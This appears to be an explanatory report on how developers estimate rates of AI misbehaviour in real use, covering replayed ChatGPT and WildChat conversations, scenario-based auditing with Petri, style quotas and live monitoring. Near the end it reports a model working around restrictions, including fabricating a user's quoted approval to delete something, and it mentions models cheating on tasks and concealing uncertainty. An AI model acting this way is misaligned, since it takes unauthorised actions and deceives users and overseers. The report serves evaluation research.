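Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

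The loss of accuracy is fairly small, considering that WildChat's messages are two to three years older than the traffic they were used to represent and come from an unusual group of users. A public collection of real messages can give a rough idea of which failures are common, even if it isn't a good match for current users.

The results are much worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours than for the others. (This can't be the same measure as their average error for all misaligned behaviours, which is only 3.6-fold.) About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. They also found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real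 rate, so a single estimate can be far off.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The effect was greatest for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic program in which one model tests another in invented scenarios. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs, although Petri's scenarios look nothing like short everyday chats.

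So prompts don't always have to resemble users' messages to rank models correctly. The rankings may agree because both reflect general quality, since a model that follows instructions badly is likely to do worse in both tests. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured the company's models. Developers also can't tell from a ranking how often their model will fail.

### Missing users and rare failures

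Privacy limits whose messages a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

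These exclusions probably affect the mix of messages. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and someone who needs a contract checked will often attach it. The ChatGPT forecasts therefore apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic, and a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can't assume the forecasts apply to its own customers.

Old conversations also can't contain uses that a new model makes possible. If earlier models couldn't edit video, few users will have asked them to. Users may also adapt, for example by giving a better model harder work. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show what the user would have written next. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but people used the models in those experiments in much the same way as their predecessors.

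A sample of real messages may be too small to catch very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers still need red-team prompts to test for failures that could kill people.

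Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the results for this oversampling. The correction would use the same principle as reweighting a test.

### Style quotas and results by style

Developers who can't replay conversations can set quotas for the style of their test prompts, such as 50% terse or 20% with spelling mistakes. To set realistic quotas, they need to know how common each style is among users. A company can publish those percentages without publishing anyone's messages.

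A quota controls only the features it names, so a test could contain the right number of short, lower-case prompts and still consist of exam questions that no user would ask. If developers fill the quota by having a model shorten their existing prompts, the model may remove facts or exaggerate the style, as happened when Zhang and Yu imitated terse customers. It is safer to use messages from users who have agreed to share them.

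Testers can also report a separate failure rate for each style. In the earlier example, the model failed on 6% of terse prompts and 2% of full sentences, and the overall failure rate was 2.8%. With the separate rates, a company whose customers write tersely 90% of the time could estimate its own failure rate at about 5.6%.

Each style needs enough prompts for a reliable result. With 200 terse prompts and a 6% failure rate, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points. With 500 prompts, it is about 2.1. Developers therefore can't divide a small test into many styles and still learn much about each.

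Reporting results by writing style would also make deployment simulation more informative. Williams and colleagues break down their results by behaviour. If a developer also grouped the replayed messages by length or spelling, it could see which users the model fails most often, without anyone having to imitate them. Differences between the groups could still come from what people ask rather than how they write, so the developer would need to compare messages about similar subjects.

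### Practice at other companies

Anthropic relies more on invented scenarios. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes about 4,100 test sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, most of them written by hand. In each session, one model investigates another and can play the user and simulate the tools. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios don't reflect the mix of situations in real use and uses the scores mainly to compare models.

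Anthropic starts some sessions from real internal conversations, but only sparingly. It says this is because the test can become too closely fitted to one situation, and because a conversation written by one model is unusual input for another. OpenAI's method also has the problem of unusual input, but the problem of close fitting is less serious when a developer replays hundreds of thousands of different conversations.

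Anthropic has worked on making the setting more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. This raised the tests' "realism win rate", a measure of how well they pass for real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Anthropic has since released an add-on for Petri called Dish, which can run tests with a model's real system prompt.

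Companies can also monitor a model in real use on a small scale. Anthropic monitored its employees' use of Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of the same model, and found that it worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something, so it made up a quotation in which the user approved the deletion.

Before release, Anthropic also tried the model on some of its customers in A/B tests, which give different users different models. It analysed about 20,000 of these conversations from its chat service and another 20,000 from its coding agent, using software designed to protect privacy. The system card uses them to describe the emotional tone of the model's replies, but developers could also use such conversations to measure failure rates. Real users respond to the new model, and the model uses real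 tools, so the developer doesn't have to simulate either. But any harm the model causes affects real people, and 20,000 conversations are too few to measure the rate of a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

Nubank, a digital bank, runs simulations before live tests. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank's developers run 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes to find faults before customers do. In these conversations, tools that could change an account return artificial responses, so the simulations don't test delays or lasting account changes. The bank therefore bases its release decisions on results with real customers.
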